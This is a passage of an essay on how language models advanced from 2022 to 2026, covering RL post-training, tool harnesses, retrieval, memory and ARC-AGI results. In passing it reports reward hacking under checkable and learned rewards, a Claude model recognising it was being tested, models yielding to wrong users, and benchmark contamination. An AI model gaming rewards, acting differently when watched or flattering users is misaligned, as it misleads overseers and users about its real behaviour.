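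The table shows the same unstable relationship between log-perplexity and index score. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, log-perplexity fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. At that rate, the fall of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would correspond to a gain of about 50 points. The actual gain was 27, even though OpenAI had also kept improving its reinforcement learning. Nobody can therefore convert one measure into the other with much confidence. The smaller gain does not prove that better prediction now helps less, because points on the index may be harder to earn at some levels than at others.

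Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at each level. OpenAI's chart marks abilities alongside the models. From its labels, the forum writer gw (2026) guesses in *gw's Shortform* that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. After seeing the chart, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, as thezvi quotes him, that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear where on it. A theory that links text prediction to ability is much more convincing if people can use it to forecast which ability comes next.

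Two things that improve over the same years will appear related even if neither causes the other. Between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI changed its models' size, data, reinforcement learning and tools. gw adds that the company had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and probably applied two years of ordinary research at once in early 2026. If so, the sudden fall in log-perplexity reflects several improvements arriving together, and the chart doesn't show how much each contributed. The measurement is also open to doubt, because OpenAI's sample of code is small and its newer models may simply have trained on more code.

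Comparing models that are similar in other ways is more informative. Anthropic put four Claude models of different strengths through the same round of post-training and tested how often they misbehaved. According to 机器之心, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the weakest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the strongest. This suggests that better predictors also learn more from the training that follows, as Pachocki's view implies. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise it was being tested, which could have improved its behaviour.

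Ivanov tried to separate the two influences on ability itself, using 19 reasoning models with published parameters. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, so models of similar age differed in how well they predicted text. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and the log-perplexity of its pretrained version. The formula accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. It gave nearly the same answer whether he measured log-perplexity on web pages, code or other text, which makes the amount of code in recent training data a less serious worry.

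Scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same log-perplexity. The best scores among published models rose by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 per cent of that pace (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent) would have continued if prediction had stopped improving. Better prediction does not necessarily explain all of the rest, since larger models predict better and may also respond better to reinforcement learning. Ivanov is also unsure whether the estimate applies to the unpublished models of the leading companies, which spend far more on both stages of training.

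## 2022 to 2026: the training, tools and memory added to language models

GPT-3 only continued text. The *agents* of 2026 carry out tasks in many steps, using the result of each action to choose the next, but each is still built around a text predictor. Developers changed the predictor's parameters by training it to imitate good answers, training it on human preferences, and using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They also gave it tools, document search and stored memory, which leave its parameters unchanged. The software that supplies these additions and runs the predictor in a loop is called the *harness*.

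Fixing a small software bug can show what each addition does. An online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but it charges £4 to customers who spend exactly £50. One line of the shop's program is wrong because it waives the charge for totals greater than 50 instead of 50 or more.

### From continuing a complaint to answering it

If a user gives a complaint and the faulty code to a language model trained only to predict text, it may continue with "Same here since the last update". A user could get GPT-3 to repair the code by first typing several example complaints with their repairs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) aimed to make GPT-3 answer without such examples. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

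OpenAI researchers hired 40 contractors. In the first step, the contractors wrote good answers to customers' requests and to some requests of their own, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 such examples. The model learns to imitate these answers through the same next-token training as before, on different text. A model trained on many requests followed by helpful answers will tend to write helpful answers.

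It is often easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. In the second step, therefore, the contractors ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained another network, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score that fits these rankings. It turns scores into predicted preferences with the formula

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

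Suppose two answers both fix the delivery charge, but A changes one character and explains why, while B rewrites the whole file. If the reward model scores them 2 and 0.5, it predicts that people will choose A 82 per cent of the time. If a contractor chooses A, training moves the scores slightly further apart. In the third step, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to give answers with higher scores.

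The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. When summarising a text or answering from one, InstructGPT invented facts in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

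These results measure how useful people found the answers. They don't show that the small model stored more knowledge than a model more than a hundred times its size, and it probably stored much less. But InstructGPT did generalize beyond the answers it was trained to imitate. It could follow instructions about program code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although its fine-tuning data contained very few of either.

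### Learning from answers that a program can check

A reward model predicts what people will like, and people may like a repair that is presented confidently but doesn't work. Some answers can be checked without asking anyone. For the shop, three tests would be enough: delivery must cost £4 on an order of £49, and nothing on orders of £50 and £80.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-documented experiment with rewards of this kind. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters and skipped imitation altogether. Their model, R1-Zero, wrote 16 attempts at each problem in mathematics, programming or logic. A program rewarded correct final answers, and also rewarded the model for putting its working between the required markers. Nothing graded the working itself. For each attempt, the training procedure then calculated

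advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16 attempts) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts to repair the shop's program pass the tests and earn a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each successful attempt then has an advantage of 1.73, and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and the tokens in the failed ones less likely.

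R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in this way. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the human competitors' average. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly rechecked earlier steps and tried alternatives, although nobody had shown it examples of doing so.

R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and handled ordinary requests poorly. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, from the same pretrained model, alternating imitation with reinforcement learning.

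| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after first imitation | R1 after first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 mathematics | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Following precise instructions | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |
| Winning comparisons on general requests | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 87.6% |
| Repairing faults in real software | 43.2% | 39.6% | 44.6% | 49.2% |

Each kind of training mostly improved the skills it targeted. After training on a few thousand conversational solutions, R1 followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but was worse at mathematics. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems then recovered most of the mathematical ability but hardly changed performance on general requests, which improved most in the last stage, when DeepSeek added rewards based on preferences. Software repair improved least. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning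 on such tasks because running a large program's tests takes a long time.

Checkable rewards can also go wrong. If the shop's tests covered only the orders of £50 and £80, a program that never charged for delivery would pass, and training would reinforce it. This problem is worse with learned reward models, because long training tends to produce answers that score well without being good. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

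### Whether reinforcement learning creates an ability

The rise from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent may mean that R1-Zero learned to solve problems that were beyond the pretrained model, or that it became more reliable at producing solutions that the pretrained model already wrote occasionally. Guo and colleagues thought that pretrained models have great potential for reasoning, which reinforcement learning unlocks. They noted that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers that OpenAI's models had written.

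Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two explanations with a measure called *pass@k*. It counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Consider two faults in the shop's program, the delivery charge and a wrong date on invoices, with invented probabilities.

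| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of repairing the delivery charge in one attempt | 1% | 60% |
| Chance of repairing the invoice date in one attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 1% | 30% |
| Average pass@256 | 92% | 50% |

After training, the model does much better with one attempt but worse with 256. Training made one style of repair common and eliminated another that the invoices needed.

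Researchers cannot observe *p* directly, so they run *n* attempts and count the *c* correct ones. They then calculate the share of all possible selections of *k* attempts that include at least one correct attempt. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, 56 of the 120 possible selections of three contain no correct attempt, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53 per cent.

Yue and colleagues found a milder form of the table's pattern in real models. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics problems, then tested it on those problems and on similar ones left out of the training.

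| Problems | Attempts | Before | After 450 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 1 | 9.9% | 42.5% |
| Used in training | 256 | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| Not used in training | 1 | 10.2% | 28.3% |
| Not used in training | 256 | 69.1% | 63.9% |

In another comparison, a pretrained model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. The same model after reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. Some of these successes could have been lucky guesses, so the researchers checked the pretrained model's working on the hardest problems it had solved in an easier test. For 24 of the 25 problems, it had produced at least one valid derivation. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing almost never works because an answer must pass every test. They concluded that current reinforcement learning adds no new kinds of reasoning.

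An experiment with a made-up number system gives some idea of what reinforcement learning does. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model to work forwards from a known start and backwards from a known result, with each method suited to one of two types of problem. A model that had learned both methods chose between them at random and got about 80 per cent of the easy problems right. Reinforcement learning on harder problems taught it when to use each method, and it got at least 95 per cent of those problems right. Models that had learned only one method levelled off at 50 or 60 per cent, and the researchers saw no new method appear.

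The formula for the advantage helps explain this limit. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on training. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning therefore learns nothing from problems that are slightly too hard for it.

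Some researchers have nevertheless trained models to do more than they could after pretraining. ProRL, a 2025 method from Nvidia researchers, continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL enabled a model to solve letter puzzles on which the pretrained version did poorly. Sun and colleagues then built a cleaner test from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about factories that sort robots. They invented a programming language for its puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions before.

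On one family of these puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters failed in all of 128 attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning did not help. The researchers then rewarded partial success, measured by how many tests a program passed, and after about 100 steps switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For another 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the puzzles, and then its score rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent. This is hard to describe as making an existing solution more frequent, unless one counts solutions too rare for anyone to have found by repeated attempts. In a second set of tasks, which involved simulating bouncing balls, trained models coped with harder problems and new combinations of familiar ones, but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of idea.

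Cai and colleagues had a teacher provide the first success. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 20 worked solutions to problems at the edge of its ability, then trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. The worked solutions presumably caused much of the gain, since Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model's solutions raises pass@k at every *k* they tried.

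In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all of the pretraining, so they could measure its effect. They pretrained very small models on artificial word problems with 2 to 10 steps of arithmetic. Reinforcement learning on problems of this length improved the models' first attempts but not pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. When they used problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the models could only just solve, pass@128 rose by up to 42 per cent on problems longer than any in pretraining. They also changed the setting of the problems, for instance from a zoo to a school. Reinforcement learning failed in the new setting if that setting had made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data or less, but worked well if it had made up 1 per cent.

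Most of these results are compatible, as Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths*. If a model already sometimes produces whole solutions, reinforcement learning makes them common. If it has every necessary skill but never combines them, reinforcement learning can teach the combination, provided that something makes a first success achievable. If a skill is missing, developers usually have to supply it through other training first. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether a new combination of old skills is a new ability. In ordinary speech it is, since a programmer who repairs an unfamiliar fault also combines steps learned earlier. But in every case, the experiments indicate that pretraining contributes a large share of the ability. They also used models with 100 million to 32 billion parameters, so they may underestimate the effect of reinforcement learning on the leading companies'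 much larger models.

An ability that shows up once in 256 attempts is also of very little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt is right. The shop's owner could run all 256 repairs through the tests and keep one that passes. A patient cannot check 256 diagnoses that way, so for the patient, only a model that is usually right has the ability.

### Tools and the loop around the model

A language model produces only text, so the harness has to turn some of that text into action. The prompt describes a few commands the model may write, such as one that opens a file and one that runs the tests. When the model writes a command, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again.

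With these tools, nobody has to paste in the faulty line. The model can search the shop's code for "delivery", open the right file, make the change and run the tests. If a test then fails because another part of the program counts money in pence, so that 50 means 50p, the model can read the error message and revise the change. The harness also has to determine when the loop stops and which actions need a person's permission, such as putting the new program on the live website.

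R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator. Developers have since trained models inside the harness, so that they practise with the tools they will use. *OpenForgeRL*, published in July 2026, compares 100 runs of an agent that had only imitated good examples with 100 runs after reinforcement learning. General-purpose commands fell from 22.6 to 13.9 per cent of the agent's tool use because it chose specialised tools more often. In a second harness, it also got better at reading back its own changes and at finishing a task after a command had failed. Recovering from errors was still its weakest skill and may need separate training.

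In an April 2026 interview with Kantrowitz (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*), OpenAI's president gave much of the credit for recent progress to the software surrounding the model. Brockman said that over the past couple of years it had become "no longer just about the model" but also about the harness, meaning how the model gets its context, what it is connected to and which actions it can take. OpenAI had built several slightly different harnesses and was merging them into one for all its products.

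Some researchers think the outer layer should do far more. Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, argues that language models are necessary but not sufficient for AGI, because they supply patterns but lack a separate layer that checks conclusions, keeps track of commitments and decides when to stop. In this view, reinforcement learning only makes a model better at imitating deliberation. Chang reports that as OpenAI's models became more capable, they became more likely to give in to users who were wrong, with a rate of 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.1. However, R1-Zero and the *OpenForgeRL* agent learned to check their work through reinforcement learning, which suggests that training can supply part of what Chang wants from a separate layer. The shop's tests are the simplest kind of outside check, and their results don't depend on how fluently a model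 explains its work.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue for many specialised agents in place of one large model. Their simplest calculation supposes that data vary along *D* independent dimensions in total but that each of *K* tasks involves at most *d* of them. With *N* training examples and all constants left out,

error of one model ≈ *N*^(−1/*D*)  and  error of *K* specialists ≈ *K* × *N*^(−1/*d*)

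With a million examples, 12 dimensions and 10 specialists with 3 dimensions each, the error is about 0.32 for the single model and 0.10 for the specialists. This is a modern version of Voss's argument that a general system wastes capacity on other tasks, and the design resembles the "big switch statement" that Adams and colleagues warned against. The calculation assumes that somebody has already divided the tasks cleanly and that a router almost never picks the wrong specialist. It also leaves out any benefit the single model gets from what the tasks have in common, which Google's 2016 translation network had shown.

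### Looking a document up and learning what it says

Suppose the shop's written policy says that free delivery depends on the total after discounts. No model could have learned this from the public web. *Retrieval* solves this by searching a collection of documents and adding the relevant passages to the prompt. It is the main contribution of information retrieval (IR) to current systems, and the search itself can use quite old methods.

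Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model a search tool based on BM25, a refinement of the term weighting that early web engines used. They asked it questions such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" and gave it ten paragraphs to search for each question, two of which were useful. The model must first find the director's name and then use it in a second search. If each attempt allows only one search, repeated attempts will not help, because the model cannot write the second query until it has read the result of the first.

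With up to five searches and 64 attempts per question, the pretrained and instruction-tuned model solved 77 of 100 such questions at least once. After reinforcement learning it solved 81, while a version trained to imitate correct searches on the same training questions solved 73. Reinforcement learning gained five questions over the starting model and lost one, a difference that could easily be chance. Its advantage over imitation is more convincing, because it solved nine questions that the imitation-trained version missed and missed only one that version solved. Zhai and colleagues traced the improvement mainly to how the agent used the paragraphs it found, and much less to its choice of searches.

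When a language model uses a search engine as a tool, the model generates the queries, processes the results and determines whether to search again. The search engine can still work by counting words, although Larry Page had expected the search engine itself to become intelligent.

A document in the prompt affects the model only while it is there, so the shop can change its policy in the morning and the model will apply the new version in the afternoon. A user can also check the passage an answer relies on. But retrieval works only if a person or system recognizes the need to search. A model that treats the delivery fault as a simple comparison error will not look for a discount policy, whereas a programmer who has learned the shop's rules would see the connection at once.

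A model may also be unable to use information it has been given. The Manufactoria puzzles used a new language, which the prompt explained, but the model still failed all 128 attempts. After training, the same model solved nearly every puzzle of that type.

Stored *memory* lets a system retrieve information from its own past use. The harness saves notes, such as that a shop counts money in pence and its owner dislikes long explanations, and puts them into later prompts. Brockman told Kantrowitz that using ChatGPT before it had memory was almost like talking to a stranger. A system with notes can look up a word that its user invented a month earlier. But the notes don't change the model's parameters, and researchers disagree about whether they can replace *continual learning*, in which a system makes lasting improvements through use.

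### Practice environments as teaching

OpenAI's models did very well in programming competitions, but Brockman told Kantrowitz that they had never seen a real company's code, "which is messy". Around mid-2025, a team at OpenAI began to list what was missing and to build training environments that expose models to real software work, including odd interruptions.

A practice environment for the delivery fault might contain a copy of the shop's program with the fault in it, a customer's complaint, the usual tools, and hidden tests that determine the reward. The model can attempt the repair thousands of times without charging any real customer the wrong amount. Laboratories also pay specialists to write tasks and marking schemes in fields such as law and medicine, where a computer cannot check an answer just by running it.

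Published figures show how this kind of work grew and how much of it machines took over. In 2022, 40 contractors ranked answers to 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT. For R1 in 2025, DeepSeek trained its model of helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, judged by an earlier DeepSeek model, and its model of safety on 106,000 labelled answers. People collected the problems and answers for R1-Zero, but its 5.3 million attempts needed no human marking.

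Much of this would be familiar to the AGI researchers of 2007. Goertzel had wanted programs to learn from teachers in a virtual preschool, and in 1950 Turing had proposed educating a child machine by reward and punishment. They were right that text written for other purposes would not be enough for a capable assistant. Developers have also rediscovered the importance of a curriculum. Zhang and colleagues got the best results from problems slightly harder than those a model could already do.

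*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (September 2026) compares training on separate skills with training on tasks that combine them. Training on the combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on separate skills was less useful for the combined tasks. Qu similarly found that some small models that had mastered every step of a problem learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never put the steps together. Pennachin and Goertzel had earlier made much the same argument about modules that engineers build in isolation. In the recent work, however, a single network learned both the skills and how to combine them, and the remedy was to change the training tasks.

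Language models read first and practise afterwards, the reverse of Goertzel's order. This seems to be necessary for this type of system. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, practice in a new setting failed unless pretraining had included at least a few simple examples of that setting. Another type of system might still learn in Goertzel's order, as young children do.

Current teaching also does not meet Voss's demand for continuous learning, because it ends when training ends. People still choose the tasks in a practice environment, and developers train the model before releasing it. The model that repairs the shop's program on Monday has the same parameters on Friday, even if something went wrong in between.

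### How far this was work on language

To test the training method NLP researchers were using, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of standard NLP tasks rewritten as instructions. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a common baseline 73 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the FLAN model and 27 per cent for the T0 model. One reason is that customers wanted help with different tasks. About 46 per cent of their requests were to write something, while classifying a text and answering questions about a supplied passage, two staples of NLP, together made up about 6 per cent.

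Preference training made GPT-3 worse at some NLP tests, including French-to-English translation, until the researchers mixed some of the original pretraining back in. So by 2022, making a model a better general assistant was no longer the same as making it better at NLP. The training method came from work on simulated robots and Atari games, although other researchers had already used it for summarising text. R1-Zero's rewards came from answer keys and test programs, and building a harness is mostly ordinary software engineering. Most of what developers added after pretraining was therefore a different kind of work from NLP, especially the training.

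The work did not necessarily need a separate AGI project, since a company that only wanted to sell a programming assistant would have had reason to make every addition. OpenAI, by Brockman's account, built its messy training environments because it had fallen behind in making its models usable for real programming. None of the additions required a theory of how a mind's parts fit together, like the one Goertzel tried to work out for Novamente.

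The language model has also remained central to the design. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the debate over how far text models can go was settled, and that they would lead to AGI. OpenAI had just stopped offering its video generator, Sora, which has a different underlying design from the GPT models, and moved that research to robotics. It kept its image generator, which uses the GPT design, because work on either the generator or the GPT models could also improve the other.

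## 2019 to 2026: tests of generality and how models score on them

If developers can build a practice environment for any task that has a test, a high score may mean only that they built one for that task. François Chollet, then at Google, raised a version of this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), before anyone trained language models in such environments. He objected that AI researchers still judged intelligence by comparing machines with people at specific tasks, such as board games and video games. A developer can usually improve a machine's skill at one task by building in more knowledge or supplying more data, so the score partly measures the developer's effort.

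### Skill and what it cost to acquire

Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out several weights, his formula is

intelligence = average over many tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Generalising is harder the more the situations in a test differ from those the system has practised. Prior knowledge is what the system knew about the task at the start, and experience is what it has taken in since.

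Suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar card game to the same standard. In invented units, the game's difficulty is 10 and each program starts with 4 units of prior knowledge. The first needs 996 units of experience, from millions of practice games, and the second needs 6. The first scores 10/(4 + 996) = 0.01 and the second scores 10/(4 + 6) = 1, although they play equally well.

In the full theory, these quantities are the lengths of the shortest computer programs that can do certain tasks. No method can calculate these lengths in every case, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for scoring systems.

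Adding more tests does not solve the problem if developers know the tests in advance. A company could prepare a system separately for each of 50 tests and get an excellent average, but the system might still fail a 51st. Two earlier proposals also set no limit on this kind of preparation. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson suggested checking how many ordinary paid jobs a machine could do, and Wozniak's coffee test requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

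### Puzzles that are hard to study for

Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, consists of puzzles made of coloured squares. Its organisers now call the original version ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of grids. An unstated rule changes the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the second version in which coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key for colouring larger shapes. If the grid has a red rectangle with one hole, a blue one with two and a green one with three, a larger shape with two holes must become blue and one with three must become green. The solver must count and recognise shapes but needs no language or facts about the world. The organisers keep the puzzles used for official scores secret.

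Here "experience" means the few examples in one puzzle, and "skill" means the rule. As *PotARCin* (2026) points out, this differs from continual learning. A system could solve every puzzle without remembering any of them afterwards.

Two people who tried the secret ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The language model GPT-3 scored zero in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5 per cent in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) from ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests. Developers had scaled up language models more than ten-thousandfold between 2020 and early 2024.

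In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent with six attempts at each puzzle. With 1,024 attempts and 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5 per cent.

Chollet argues that an ordinary language model has picked up millions of small programs from text and responds to a prompt by fetching and applying the one that fits. This works for familiar tasks, but the puzzle with the holes requires a new combination of counting, matching and colouring. He thinks o3 can build that combination by writing out and comparing many possible lines of reasoning, though he was guessing at the details because OpenAI had not published them.

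He also wrote that the result "proves that architecture is everything", which is too strong. OpenAI had trained o3 with reinforcement learning, and o3 was hardly better than GPT-4o at predicting text. The result is good evidence that better prediction was not the cause, but it does not show that o3 had a new kind of network.

OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and the version it later released scored 53 per cent at its medium setting. The test also had a weakness, because nearly half of its secret puzzles could be solved by a method that requires very little intelligence in Chollet's sense. In the first competition, in 2020, the winner solved only about 20 per cent of them, but Chollet and colleagues found that all the entries together had solved 49 per cent, mostly by having a computer try enormous numbers of simple programs.

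### ARC-AGI-2 and the problem of practice

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, was meant to be harder to solve by brute force. Its puzzles combine several rules, or have steps that each depend on the result of the last. The designers tested candidate puzzles on about 400 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people had solved. ARC Prize can therefore say that people solve all of them, but individual testers got about a third of their attempts wrong.

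In May 2025 no system scored above 3 per cent. In that year's competition, which restricts entrants to modest hardware without internet access, the best score was 24 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 per cent and three other teams also passed 85. By then the leading companies' models were also above 90 per cent.

The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, doubts that all of this progress reflects better reasoning. A company can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the answers, then train on the successful solutions. After millions of repetitions, the model has practised nearly every kind of puzzle. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether or not the companies intended it. As evidence, it cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 in which the prompt contained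 only grids of numbers and never mentioned ARC. The model's working still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct colours for those numbers in ARC puzzles.

This is convincing evidence that Gemini 3 had trained on ARC material, but it does not show how many points that added. A more telling result from the 2026 competition came from a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, which scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The model is smaller than GPT-1, and its score was about twelve times what o3 had scored in May 2025. Goertzel and Wigmore had expected that for any single test somebody could write a specialised program that beats a more general system. For a while this was true of ARC-AGI-2, even though it was designed to prevent this.

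The foundation argues more broadly that reasoning models succeed in fields where the pretrained model already has enough knowledge and a program can check answers exactly. It infers that a model's reasoning is tied to its knowledge, and says that human reasoning is not. The claim about models fits the experiments on reinforcement learning. The contrast with people seems exaggerated, because people also reason better about subjects they know well.

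### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In the original prompt, AI systems were told only that this was a game and that the aim was to win. The player has to experiment to work out what counts as winning, then win several levels of increasing difficulty. There are 25 public games and 110 secret ones, which were designed to be unlike the public set.

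Adams and colleagues had proposed a test very much like this in 2012. DeepMind's Atari system of 2015 learned each game from about 38 days' worth of play, whereas ARC-AGI-3 counts every move from the first contact:

score for a level = (actions in the human baseline / actions the AI took)²

The human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores 25 per cent. If it takes 100, it scores 1 per cent. A cap stops one very quick solution from dominating the result, and later levels count for more than early ones. The maximum total is 100 per cent, but OpenAI estimates from the logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. One reason is that the baseline for each level excludes people who gave up on it.

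At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Scores on the older tests predicted scores on this one poorly, as a few results published by ARC Prize show.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October 2026 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

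A person who could solve more than 80 per cent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles would probably not be almost helpless at these games. Either the models had been trained on the older puzzles, or the ability to solve static puzzles is less closely linked to the ability to explore a game in models than in people. However, part of the difference came from how ARC Prize ran the games.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

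In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so poorly. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the result to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model therefore had to interpret the game afresh each time from a record of moves and brief notes. When that record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with *compaction*, which summarises old material. With these changes, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

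ARC Prize answered, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that its official scores leave out such settings to keep comparisons between companies fair. When GPT-6 Astra arrived in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. The *standard harness* gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The *Provider Adapter* uses the company's own features to keep the hidden reasoning between requests and to compact long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on secret games:

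| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did much better with the standard harness when it reasoned for longer, but the reasoning setting hardly mattered with the adapter. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. Without extra reasoning, there should be little hidden reasoning to keep, so the adapter's better handling of the conversation's history probably accounts for much of the gain.

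The gap implies that Astra could already work out the games and lost points mainly when it had to rebuild its understanding from notes. A person who forgot their reasoning after each move would also play badly. The 99.9 per cent is therefore the score of a model together with its harness. This matters a great deal when comparing models, but less when judging whether a general system exists, because the adapter contains no advice about the games and any developer can use the same features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent its predecessor scored using the standard harness. The like-for-like rise was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

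Some harnesses contain help with the games. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on other games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from zero to 97.1 per cent, but its score on another game stayed at zero. The researchers had supplied a strategy that suited some games, so the high score mostly reflected their intelligence.

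*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that runs an open model on a single graphics card and scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard. The agent tests its guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs into files. During a game, it learns only through these files and the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices, none of them decisive.

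Among later models, GPT-6.2 scored 100 per cent on the test in November 2026, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.1. With the standard harness, Faisal reports 81.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5 with an adapter. The choice of harness therefore also affects which company is ahead.

### What efficient play leaves out

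With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines could finish the games. Astra often compressed a game into its own shorthand, such as a list of mechanisms, their lengths and the order in which to change them.

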